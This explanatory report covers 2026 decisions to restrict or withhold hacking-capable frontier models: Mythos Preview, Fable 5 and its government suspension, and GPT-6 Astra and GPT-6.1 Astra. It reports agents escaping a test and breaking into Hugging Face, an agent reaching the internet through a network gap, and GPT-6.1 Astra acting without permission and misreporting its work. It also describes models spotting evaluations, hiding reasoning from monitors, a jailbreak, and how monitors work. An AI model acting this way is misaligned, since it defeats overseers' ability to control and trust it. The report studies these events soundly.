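Mythos Preview passed nearly all of Anthropic's older tests, so they could no longer measure its abilities. It solved all 35 hacking-competition puzzles that Anthropic gave it from a set called Cybench, on each of ten tries. CyberGym, in which a model receives a general description of a known vulnerability in open-source software and has to reproduce it, was still useful for comparing models. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of the 1,507 tasks at the first attempt, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model.

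The difference was larger when the models had to turn a flaw into an attack. Opus 4.6 had found ways to crash the Firefox 147 browser, but had written an exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic turned this task into a formal test with 50 kinds of crash and five tries at each. Mythos Preview reliably picked out the most useful flaws and wrote exploits that ran an attacker's code.

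Almost all of those successes used the same two flaws, so the 250 trials showed much less variety than one might expect. Anthropic then removed the two flaws and ran the test again. Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. The test also left out the real browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines hijacked code and that an attacker would also have needed to get past.

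Mythos Preview also found flaws in software already in use. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

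Anthropic reported these three flaws to the maintainers of the software, who fixed them. The fixes are independent evidence that the flaws were real, since maintainers have no reason to fix something that isn't broken and anyone can read the corrected code. The claim of "thousands" was much harder to verify in April, because publishing the details would have helped attackers. For many of the unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a document without revealing its contents. Once a flaw is fixed and Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had the details in April, but this doesn't show that the flaw was serious.

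The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, supplied independent evidence from a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to win. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete them all, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the improvement might be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the later one would still come out that far ahead nearly one time in five. It matters more that a model could complete the attack at all. An attacker who succeeds 30% of the time and can try three times unnoticed will get in about two times out of three.

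Anthropic's system card offers some support for the view that the company overstated the danger. An unnamed outside tester concluded that the model could carry out a complete attack on its own against at least small company networks with weak security, but did not show that it could beat stronger defences. The tester's simulated networks had no active defences, little monitoring and slow responses to an intrusion. The model failed on another network that imitated industrial control equipment, and it found no new way out of an up-to-date, properly configured sandbox. So there was no evidence in April that it could break into a well-defended bank by itself.

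But many real organisations have weak security, and a small business or a town council is more likely than a bank to resemble the simulated network. Anthropic's launch partners did not include such organisations. The tester said the results were a minimum, because the model was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Mythos* that the danger was specific and real, unlike the vaguer worry about GPT-2. He expected chaos if anyone with a credit card could use the model, because it would give attackers zero-days for essentially all software. That goes beyond what Anthropic had shown, which was flaws in every major operating system and browser and in a range of other programs. But even the narrower claim would justify a few months of caution, since nearly everyone depends on those programs.

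### Was Mythos Preview too expensive to sell?

The main rival explanation is that Anthropic limited access to Mythos because of its cost. Fortune revealed the model's existence in late March, before Anthropic had announced anything, according to the law firm Paul Weiss's history of the episode. A leaked draft of Anthropic's announcement described the model as expensive to run. Sceptics inferred that the company could not afford to offer it widely and cited safety because it was a more admirable reason.

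High running costs alone would not have forced Anthropic to refuse customers, because it could have passed the costs on to them. It had already set its partners a price of $125 per million tokens, or roughly $17 for a text of 100,000 words, which many businesses would pay for the best model available. A shortage of processors would be a better explanation, since a company can't buy thousands more overnight, however much its customers are willing to pay.

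The terms of access aren't well explained by a shortage of processors either. Anthropic allowed its partners to use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity, whereas a shortage would only require limiting how much they used it. Anthropic also promised $100 million of free use, which is odd if it had too little capacity for paying customers. The credits would, however, have earned it a lot of goodwill from some of the largest companies in the world.

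Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general release two months later, when cost was evidently still a concern. After the company restored access to Fable 5 in July, most subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on it, and after a week they had to use separate credits. Anthropic could also have controlled costs by rationing use in April, but running costs may have fallen in the meantime, so the comparison is not conclusive. Cost probably affected how many organisations Anthropic could supply in April, but the stated safety ground explains much better why it chose security teams and limited their work.

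### The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction

Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy was not what kept Mythos Preview off the market. The policy is the company's voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models.

Anthropic assessed the model against four dangers under the policy: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by the model, and a dramatic acceleration of research by AI. It concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It covered hacking, which is not one of the four dangers, in a separate part of the system card.

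Some readers took the footnote as proof that the policy had failed, because it had not stopped the release of a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell. Others thought it showed only that the policy was designed for different dangers. Both can be true. Anthropic reserves the policy for the worst outcomes, such as a threat to human survival or the breakdown of global systems, and most hacking is far less serious than that. But the company had also warned that the spread of these skills could have severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security, and a danger that large seems to deserve its own threshold.

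The policy had also become less strict shortly before. Under earlier versions, Anthropic assigned each model a safety level, which required matching safeguards, and promised to pause development if it could not put them in place. Version 3.0, adopted in February 2026, relies more on regular published reports about the overall level of risk. It also weakened the promise to pause, which no longer applies if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, 2026, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

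A reasonable argument for this change is that if a careful company stops while its rivals continue, the most advanced models will soon come from less careful companies. But the new promise applies mainly when Anthropic is far enough ahead to pause for a while and keep its lead. It also depends on Anthropic's own estimate of how far behind its rivals are, which outsiders have no good way to check.

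Anthropic dates version 3.0 of the policy to February 24, the day its staff began using Mythos Preview. The shared date doesn't show that the company rewrote its rules to suit this model, and a rewrite of that length must have taken some time. The old promise concerned developing a model without adequate safeguards, and Anthropic believed its safeguards were adequate for the dangers the policy covered.

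Anthropic's managers could have sold the model without breaking any rule or promise, so their decision to restrict it is better evidence of what they believed than compliance with a rule would have been. But they were also free to end the restriction at any time, and outsiders had no written standard to hold them to.

### Fable 5 goes on sale

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, nine weeks after it announced Mythos Preview. On the same day, it gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set its misuse classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people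 working on the problem.

Anthropic worried most about jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's safeguards. Most jailbreaks obtain only one kind of answer, but a universal jailbreak opens up a whole class of dangerous abilities. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch, and none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would, so it kept customers' data for 30 days to help it spot successful attacks, although some customers disliked this.

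This broadly met the condition Anthropic had set in April, when it said it needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. Anthropic built the safeguards and let outsiders attack them before it released the model. But it had never said how well they had to work, so nobody can show that they worked well enough.

### Who suspended Fable 5

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when Anthropic withdrew it. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, the company received an order from the US Department of Commerce barring all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on July 1, a little over 18 days later.

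| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview went to selected organisations only | Anthropic |
| June 9 | Fable 5 went on general release, and Mythos 5 went to a few partners | Anthropic |
| June 12 | Both models became unavailable | Commerce Department, for foreign nationals; Anthropic extended this to all users in order to comply |
| June 26 | Listed US organisations could use Mythos 5 again | Commerce Department |
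| June 30 | The department withdrew its controls on both models | Commerce Department |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returned to general release | Anthropic |

Officials have confirmed the government's responsibility on the record. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order as a letter to Amodei. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later defended it before a congressional committee. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post in which Lutnick announced that his department had withdrawn the controls.

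Anthropic obeyed but publicly disagreed, calling the order a misunderstanding. The suspension was therefore imposed by the government rather than chosen by the developer. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration issued the order only after failing to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. A person close to Anthropic, by contrast, told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government before the launch and received its approval. Both sources were anonymous and had an interest in defending their own side.

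### Why the government acted

The official reason, which Lutnick gave in a letter, was that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter contained no specific evidence of this. Anthropic understood the real concern to be a jailbreak, and later identified its source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to find several vulnerabilities and write an exploit for one of them.

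The two reasons are compatible, because foreign spies would have more use for a model whose safeguards they could get around. The official who spoke to Axios added a third reason, that the government needed a few weeks to strengthen its own security first. This is the same reasoning behind Project Glasswing, with the government as the defender that wanted more time.

Anthropic tested how much the jailbreak added and found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could also write the same exploit. If this is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models it used, so Amazon or the government could have repeated the comparison. The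 result is weak evidence of how dangerous Mythos Preview is, since the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report were simple.

The government has published no comparable test. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked for the technical evidence. They also asked whether other models had the same abilities and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. Asked in July about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had complained to the White House, Kessler told Congress that the decision was based on the department's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. He would neither confirm nor deny the report.

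Kessler said that such evaluations were the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic reports that researchers at the center tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Without the evaluation, outsiders can't tell whether the center changed its assessment or Lutnick feared something that stronger safeguards would not fix.

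The government may also have had a political motive for the controls. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put the company on a national security blacklist. This history makes a grudge easier to suspect, but a grudge would not explain why the government lifted the controls after less than three weeks.

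The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the main regulation the department cited concerns military intelligence in a few named countries, but the order applied to foreigners from everywhere. Export rules also normally cover handing over a technology, and a person who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, not the model. The department might reply that a foreign laboratory could train a copy on millions of collected answers. The essay responds that regulators have not usually treated the possibility of reconstructing a technology as an export of it.

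### The return of both models

The Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 back first. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on June 26 Lutnick cleared it for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees, while Fable 5 stayed blocked. Mythos 5 is the version with fewer safeguards, so the government apparently trusted a short list of known users more than it trusted filters, much as Anthropic had in April.

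Fable 5 came back with an additional classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. Anthropic and several of its partners began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks by how much they add to what people can already do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily an attacker could use them and how easy they are to find. A scale like this could provide the numerical threshold that Anthropic's condition for release lacked, if developers agreed in advance on a score at which they would delay a launch or take a model off the market.

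The order will also make later delays harder to interpret. In June the president set up a voluntary scheme that lets developers show a new model to the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had ways to limit a model's spread if they did not take part. A developer that postpones a launch after such a review may describe the delay as its own precaution when it is partly trying to avoid an order.

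On October 6, Anthropic made its most sensitive models available to more defenders by expanding its Cyber Verification Program. Security professionals can apply to the program for one of three levels of access to models including Claude Mythos 5.1, with fewer of their requests blocked. Glasswing's members moved to the Specialized Access level.

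## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra: one released with restrictions, one shelved

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser. The test, ExploitGym, involved writing exploits. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, some of the agents escaped from the test, compromised outside accounts and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, while trying to complete the work OpenAI had set them.

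After the incident, OpenAI became more wary of what its models might do without instructions, although GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it was preparing to sell, had not been involved. In September the company released GPT-6 Astra with the model's most advanced hacking abilities blocked for ordinary users, and later that month it shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

### OpenAI's pauses in training and testing

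OpenAI described its first response on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Several pauses overlapped, and news reports often treated them as one. Some of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, which trains a model using rewards.

| What OpenAI stopped | Why | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use internet tools | The Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI soon restored a limited form of code execution, then cleared other work case by case |
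| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The break-in | After two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for later versions of Astra | The break-in and Astra's hacking ability | August 28 |
| Work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | Astra's hacking ability | In stages, with much of it still paused on August 18 |
| Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | A research model reached the internet on September 20 | October 1 |

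OpenAI wrote that the new security rules had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave few figures. It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored activity. Automated detectors check each word fragment a model produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

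The September incident tested these arrangements. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that an agent in training, which was supposed to work offline, found a gap in the network's address-lookup system and contacted a public chatbot. The monitor alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the training run. If the alert had top priority, this was well over the 30-minute limit.

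OpenAI used the pause that followed to attack its own defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it sent teams of agents to try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and badly configured services, and some reached the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's maintainers published a record of the flaw and released updated versions. Outsiders can therefore check at least that part of the work.

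METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told both groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but as of October, neither had verified the fixes.

### What "Critical" means

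OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes it as a way of deciding which safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High for hacking. The next threshold is Critical, and a model can reach it in either of two ways:

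- Without human intervention, it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish.

A Critical rating requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI has to guard against criminals using the model and against the model taking harmful actions by itself, which could happen even if the model is never released.

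On the night of August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" a Critical rating for Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. It paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet tighter rules on network access, isolation and the protection of the model's weights.

OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws, disclosed between June and August, in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. While working on them, Astra found and used two further flaws that nobody had reported. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports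 that Astra ran an attacker's code in 31.5% of attempts on what appears to be the same test.

OpenAI also had experts test Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. Astra built a complete attack that started when the browser opened a file, escaped the browser's sandbox, and let Astra run commands on the computer. In April, Anthropic had tested Mythos Preview's browser exploits without a sandbox. On the operating system, Astra combined several new flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

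These results cover one browser and one operating system in detail, but the definition of a Critical rating refers to "many" systems. A company that wanted to avoid the rating could have argued that the evidence fell short. OpenAI applied it anyway, although customers who defend networks also take a Critical rating as a sign that the product is very capable.

The UK AI Security Institute later tested both models independently on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had spent five months building. The network had no deliberately planted route for an attacker, and the institute had expected it to defeat every model released in 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6 Astra broke in on every run it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. That difference is about what one would expect if GPT-6 Astra was Critical and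 GPT-5.6 Sol only High. The institute tested the models without the safeguards in the public versions, so the results show what the models can do, not what a customer could get from them.

No model broke into a fully protected target in an evaluation by the security firm Irregular, according to Infobae. The models tested included GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. None of them solved the 15 hardest challenges.

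### What ordinary users could not do

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the company presented the model as probably the beginning of artificial general intelligence. OpenAI limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to use a program called Daybreak Blue to extend access to more people who defend computer systems.

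For everyone else, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests and added classifiers to catch those it failed to refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It still failed to refuse about one in twelve, so the classifiers remained important. OpenAI also made Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts the company considered risky.

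A second set of monitors checked for harmful actions by Astra itself. If one flagged an action, someone using ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, might have to review it before the task could continue. A task sent through the API would stop. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted OpenAI's warning that false alarms could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

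OpenAI withheld one group of GPT-6 Astra's abilities and sold the rest, much as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. In April, by contrast, Anthropic had kept all of Mythos Preview from the public. Selling Astra with restrictions let customers use it for writing, research and ordinary programming, but it also let anyone with an account attack the safeguards.

### Was GPT-6 Astra's release delayed?

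OpenAI wrote on September 1 that it had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release" over several weeks. Outsiders cannot measure the delay because OpenAI had never published a launch date. On August 7 it described Astra only as an upcoming model, and two days before the launch it declined to say when the model would be released.

GPT-6 Astra's launch was probably delayed, because the two-week pause in reinforcement learning covered some of its training and the security rules stopped other work on the model. The delay may have been shorter than two weeks, since OpenAI's staff could have continued other preparations, or longer if the paused work had to happen in a particular order. The longer pause, which ended on August 28, affected a run for later versions and is weak evidence of when GPT-6 Astra would otherwise have been released.

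OpenAI launched Astra 27 days after first saying that the model might be Critical. That is a short time to build and test safeguards for a new level of danger, although OpenAI had been improving similar ones with each launch since February. OpenAI announced that the safeguards were good enough two days before the launch, but published the details only on launch day, in the system card. Selected outsiders had tested the model by then, but the wider public could not examine the evidence beforehand.

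*GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critical commentary on the launch, objects more broadly to the pauses, arguing that two weeks barely sets a developer back. GPT-6.1 already existed in early September, and the commentary infers that OpenAI could do most of the training for a new version within a week. The objection is weaker if OpenAI used the two weeks to make its research systems safer.

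### Conflicting tests of Astra's behavior

OpenAI justified the release partly by claiming that Astra was its best-aligned model, meaning the one most likely to act as its developers and users intended. The company's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* credited changes throughout training with making the model better at respecting security boundaries and doing only what it was authorized to do.

In one evaluation, OpenAI used the hardest ExploitGym tasks, the kind of work that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. It placed bait around the tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol took the bait in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. In another evaluation, an automated reviewer rejected an action Astra had proposed. A faulty setting would have let Astra get around the reviewer, but it never tried.

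The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software the target relies on. The attacks were simulated and harmed no real system. Astra got a perfect score on OpenAI's tests, but those tests covered different situations. Both results can therefore be accurate, and the perfect score did not show that Astra would stay within bounds everywhere.

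Astra may also have recognised some of the tests, and a model that detects a test may behave better than it would with a real customer. Transformer, a newsletter about AI policy, noted that the system card described Astra as unusually aware of being evaluated and able to alter its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations by the institute and by Apollo Research, another outside tester, and long sections on whether monitors can still follow the model's reasoning. OpenAI therefore disclosed much of the material that critics used against its claim.

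### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, less than four weeks after GPT-6 Astra's launch, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision first, and many later accounts mixed the newspaper's findings with the company's statements.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said publicly that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorization, or for telling users what work it had done. According to *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), OpenAI also said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this persistence against unauthorized behavior.

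The Journal reported that OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex in October. It also reported that in internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued with a project without asking permission, or used outside tools when that was unsafe. According to the summary in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model also showed more deceptive behavior than its predecessor and in some tests gave an inaccurate account of its actions. The New York Times reported that the model had failed to meet OpenAI's safety standards. The headline of Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, emphasizes deception, but Jain's quoted explanation is milder. A model that leaves things out of its reports is a problem even without the plan to mislead that the word "deceptive" can suggest.

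The two faults can arise from an attempt to fix a different one. OpenAI had been trying to reduce what it calls "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. For example, an agent asked to repair a program may need a password it doesn't have. A lazy agent would stop, while a good one would ask for the password. An agent trained too hard to finish tasks might find the password in another file and use it, then report only that the program works, leaving the owner unaware that it had opened a private file.

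In most earlier cases, developers worried that people might misuse the model. GPT-6.1 Astra could have harmed even honest customers, so withholding it from everyone fits the hazard better than limiting access would.

Withholding a model from release does less to protect people outside the company from agents still being tested or trained, like the ones that broke into Hugging Face and the one that reached the internet in September. OpenAI had to deal with that danger through its pauses and security work. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Jain as saying that development must be safe inside the company too, but that OpenAI has an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. OpenAI has not published that bar as a score or an error rate. It also published no figures for how often GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its instructions or misreported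 its work, so outsiders can't check how far the model fell short.

### How outside experts reacted

The British Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected comments from several researchers the next day. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said the decision should have been routine, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He also warned that a tendency to ignore boundaries could grow when many agents work together, because their combined behavior is hard to predict from tests of one agent. He acknowledged that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely this model was to cause harm.

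Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of how companies make such choices. He also warned against simply training the model until it passed the tests it had failed, because it might learn to pass them while the underlying problem remained. He said OpenAI would need evidence that the improvement carried over to new situations.

Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was more sceptical of voluntary restraint. He said the more AI companies talk about slowing down, "the less change we see", and called for enforceable rules written by governments.

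### Other reasons to hold GPT-6.1 Astra back

Digital Trends reported that OpenAI planned to find out why the model's behavior had worsened and to keep refining the underlying model, perhaps for later versions of GPT-6. TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* predicted that a modified version would probably appear fairly soon. On this reading, OpenAI skipped a disappointing update and waited for a better one, as software companies often do.

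That is probably a fair description of what happened, but it doesn't make the safety reason false. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is both unsafe and a bad product, so OpenAI would have had reason to fix it even if it cared only about keeping customers. The decision is therefore weaker evidence that OpenAI is willing to put safety ahead of profit than it would be if the model had pleased its users and endangered only other people.

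OpenAI also sold cheaper models, so some customers who might have wanted GPT-6.1 Astra could use a newer Sol model instead. It had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, and it also sold GPT-6.1 Sol, which cost developers $2 per million tokens sent to the model and $10 per million generated, a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price. These alternatives don't explain why OpenAI would cancel the larger model, since it sold Sol and Astra models side by side both before and after the decision.

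The September pause may also have contributed. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI did not train its most capable models or run them with tools. The pause presumably covered GPT-6.1 Astra, although a different model had reached the internet. If so, OpenAI lost 11 days for correcting the faults, which would have made an early October launch difficult. It could still have postponed the launch by a few weeks without dropping the version.

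OpenAI may also have had a political motive. It confirmed the decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington. It had just disclosed the September incident, and Altman had recently joined calls for the industry to slow down. OpenAI therefore stood to benefit from being seen to hold back a model, and Jain discussed the decision with the Journal on the record.

But OpenAI had not announced the October launch, so it could have shelved the model without telling anyone. Political pressure is therefore a better explanation for the September 28 announcement than for the decision itself. The announcement also had a commercial drawback, because it came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and many of those developers would have wanted the new model.

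### GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, fifty days after it confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1. *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Mint, describes the new model as more efficient at difficult tasks and better at following directions when it makes slides and spreadsheets. Developers paid 20% less for it than for GPT-6 Astra. If GPT-6.1 Astra would otherwise have launched in October, customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an improved Astra.

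SecureBio, an outside tester, received access to the new model on October 26, four weeks after the September announcement, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It found that an early version with the outer layer of biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, which SecureBio tests as a possible route to biological misuse. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request on that test. Versions with the full safeguards had refused them all along.

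Outside testing led to a correction before launch. The episode illustrates Barez's concern, because a perfect score on the test that revealed a fault doesn't prove that the model would refuse similar requests in a different form.

The system card for GPT-6.2 is the best available clue to whether OpenAI fixed the faults in GPT-6.1. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Poor reporting was one of the two faults that had led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 but said it was still investigating the omissions.

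There may be a good explanation. Failing to mention an obstacle can be less serious than falsely claiming to have done something, and GPT-6.2 may have done it less often than GPT-6.1. OpenAI may also have accepted a lower standard, since it had gone two and a half months without a new Astra and its rival Anthropic was days away from going public. OpenAI could show which is true by publishing GPT-6.1 Astra's results on the same tests.

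The new model also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Early versions of both GPT-6.2 models were easier to jailbreak, so OpenAI changed the point at which they refuse high-risk requests. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at hacking, so OpenAI tightened its default restrictions, and acknowledged that this made the model less useful than its predecessor for permitted security work.

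GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released to the public with a High rating for self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI systems. Before using it more widely in-house, OpenAI tested the model's behavior, improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the company's models and can stop them.

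## Anthropic's pause on general releases, November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In it he proposed principles for a law on frontier AI and described steps Anthropic had already taken as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles". Anthropic withheld something in three of those steps, one of which concerned pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

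| Decision | Stated ground | Condition for ending it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the general release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models | The classifiers improve |
| Delay full internal use of one frontier model | Testing was unfinished, and monitoring and controls needed strengthening | Amodei named none, but presumably the work had to be finished |
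| Move pretraining of the next model from November to January, by at least six weeks | Anthropic wanted to protect the weights from theft and improve alignment | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety and security |

### What Anthropic stopped and what it continued

Amodei wrote that the pause had delayed some launches, but he did not say which models were affected or when they would otherwise have launched. The pause did not affect models already on sale. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, three weeks before the essay. Either the pause began after that date or Anthropic did not count those updates as new frontier models.

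Amodei described the limits on internal use in the past tense, so they may have ended before he published the essay. He did not name that model either.

Mathur gave much more detail about the training delay in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reporting that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to security, alignment, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and was replacing outside software with its own. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Without knowing how serious those issues were or how many remain, outsiders can't tell how safe the model weights are now.

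Doing this work before pretraining makes sense because someone can steal a model once it exists, and training it inside a secure cluster is probably easier than moving it into one later.

Amodei said that no security incident or credible concern about one had caused the training delay. This distinguishes it from an earlier pause. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the summer. Each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. Amodei mentioned no comparable criteria for starting pretraining in January.

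Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller-scale research will continue during the delay. Developers commonly test new methods on small models before using them on a large one, so Anthropic may start training in January with a better plan than it had in November. If so, the delay will set its next model back by less than six weeks' worth of progress.

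### A classifier below standard

A misuse classifier estimates how likely a request or answer is to be dangerous, and the company sets the threshold for blocking it. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also interrupts more honest customers, and only a better classifier can reduce both missed attacks and mistaken blocks at once.

Even a low error rate matters, because an attacker can reword a blocked request and try again. If a classifier catches 98% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If it catches 99.9%, the chance falls to about 5%. A company can ban an account after a few blocked attempts, but the attacker can open another.

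The harm from each miss also grows with the model's ability. An attacker who gets past the classifier on a weak model may receive an exploit that doesn't work, while a stronger model might supply one that does. A classifier that is good enough for one model can therefore be inadequate for a more capable one. This is consistent with Amodei's explanation, which Johnson quotes, that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". It would also explain why Anthropic continued to sell Fable 5.2.

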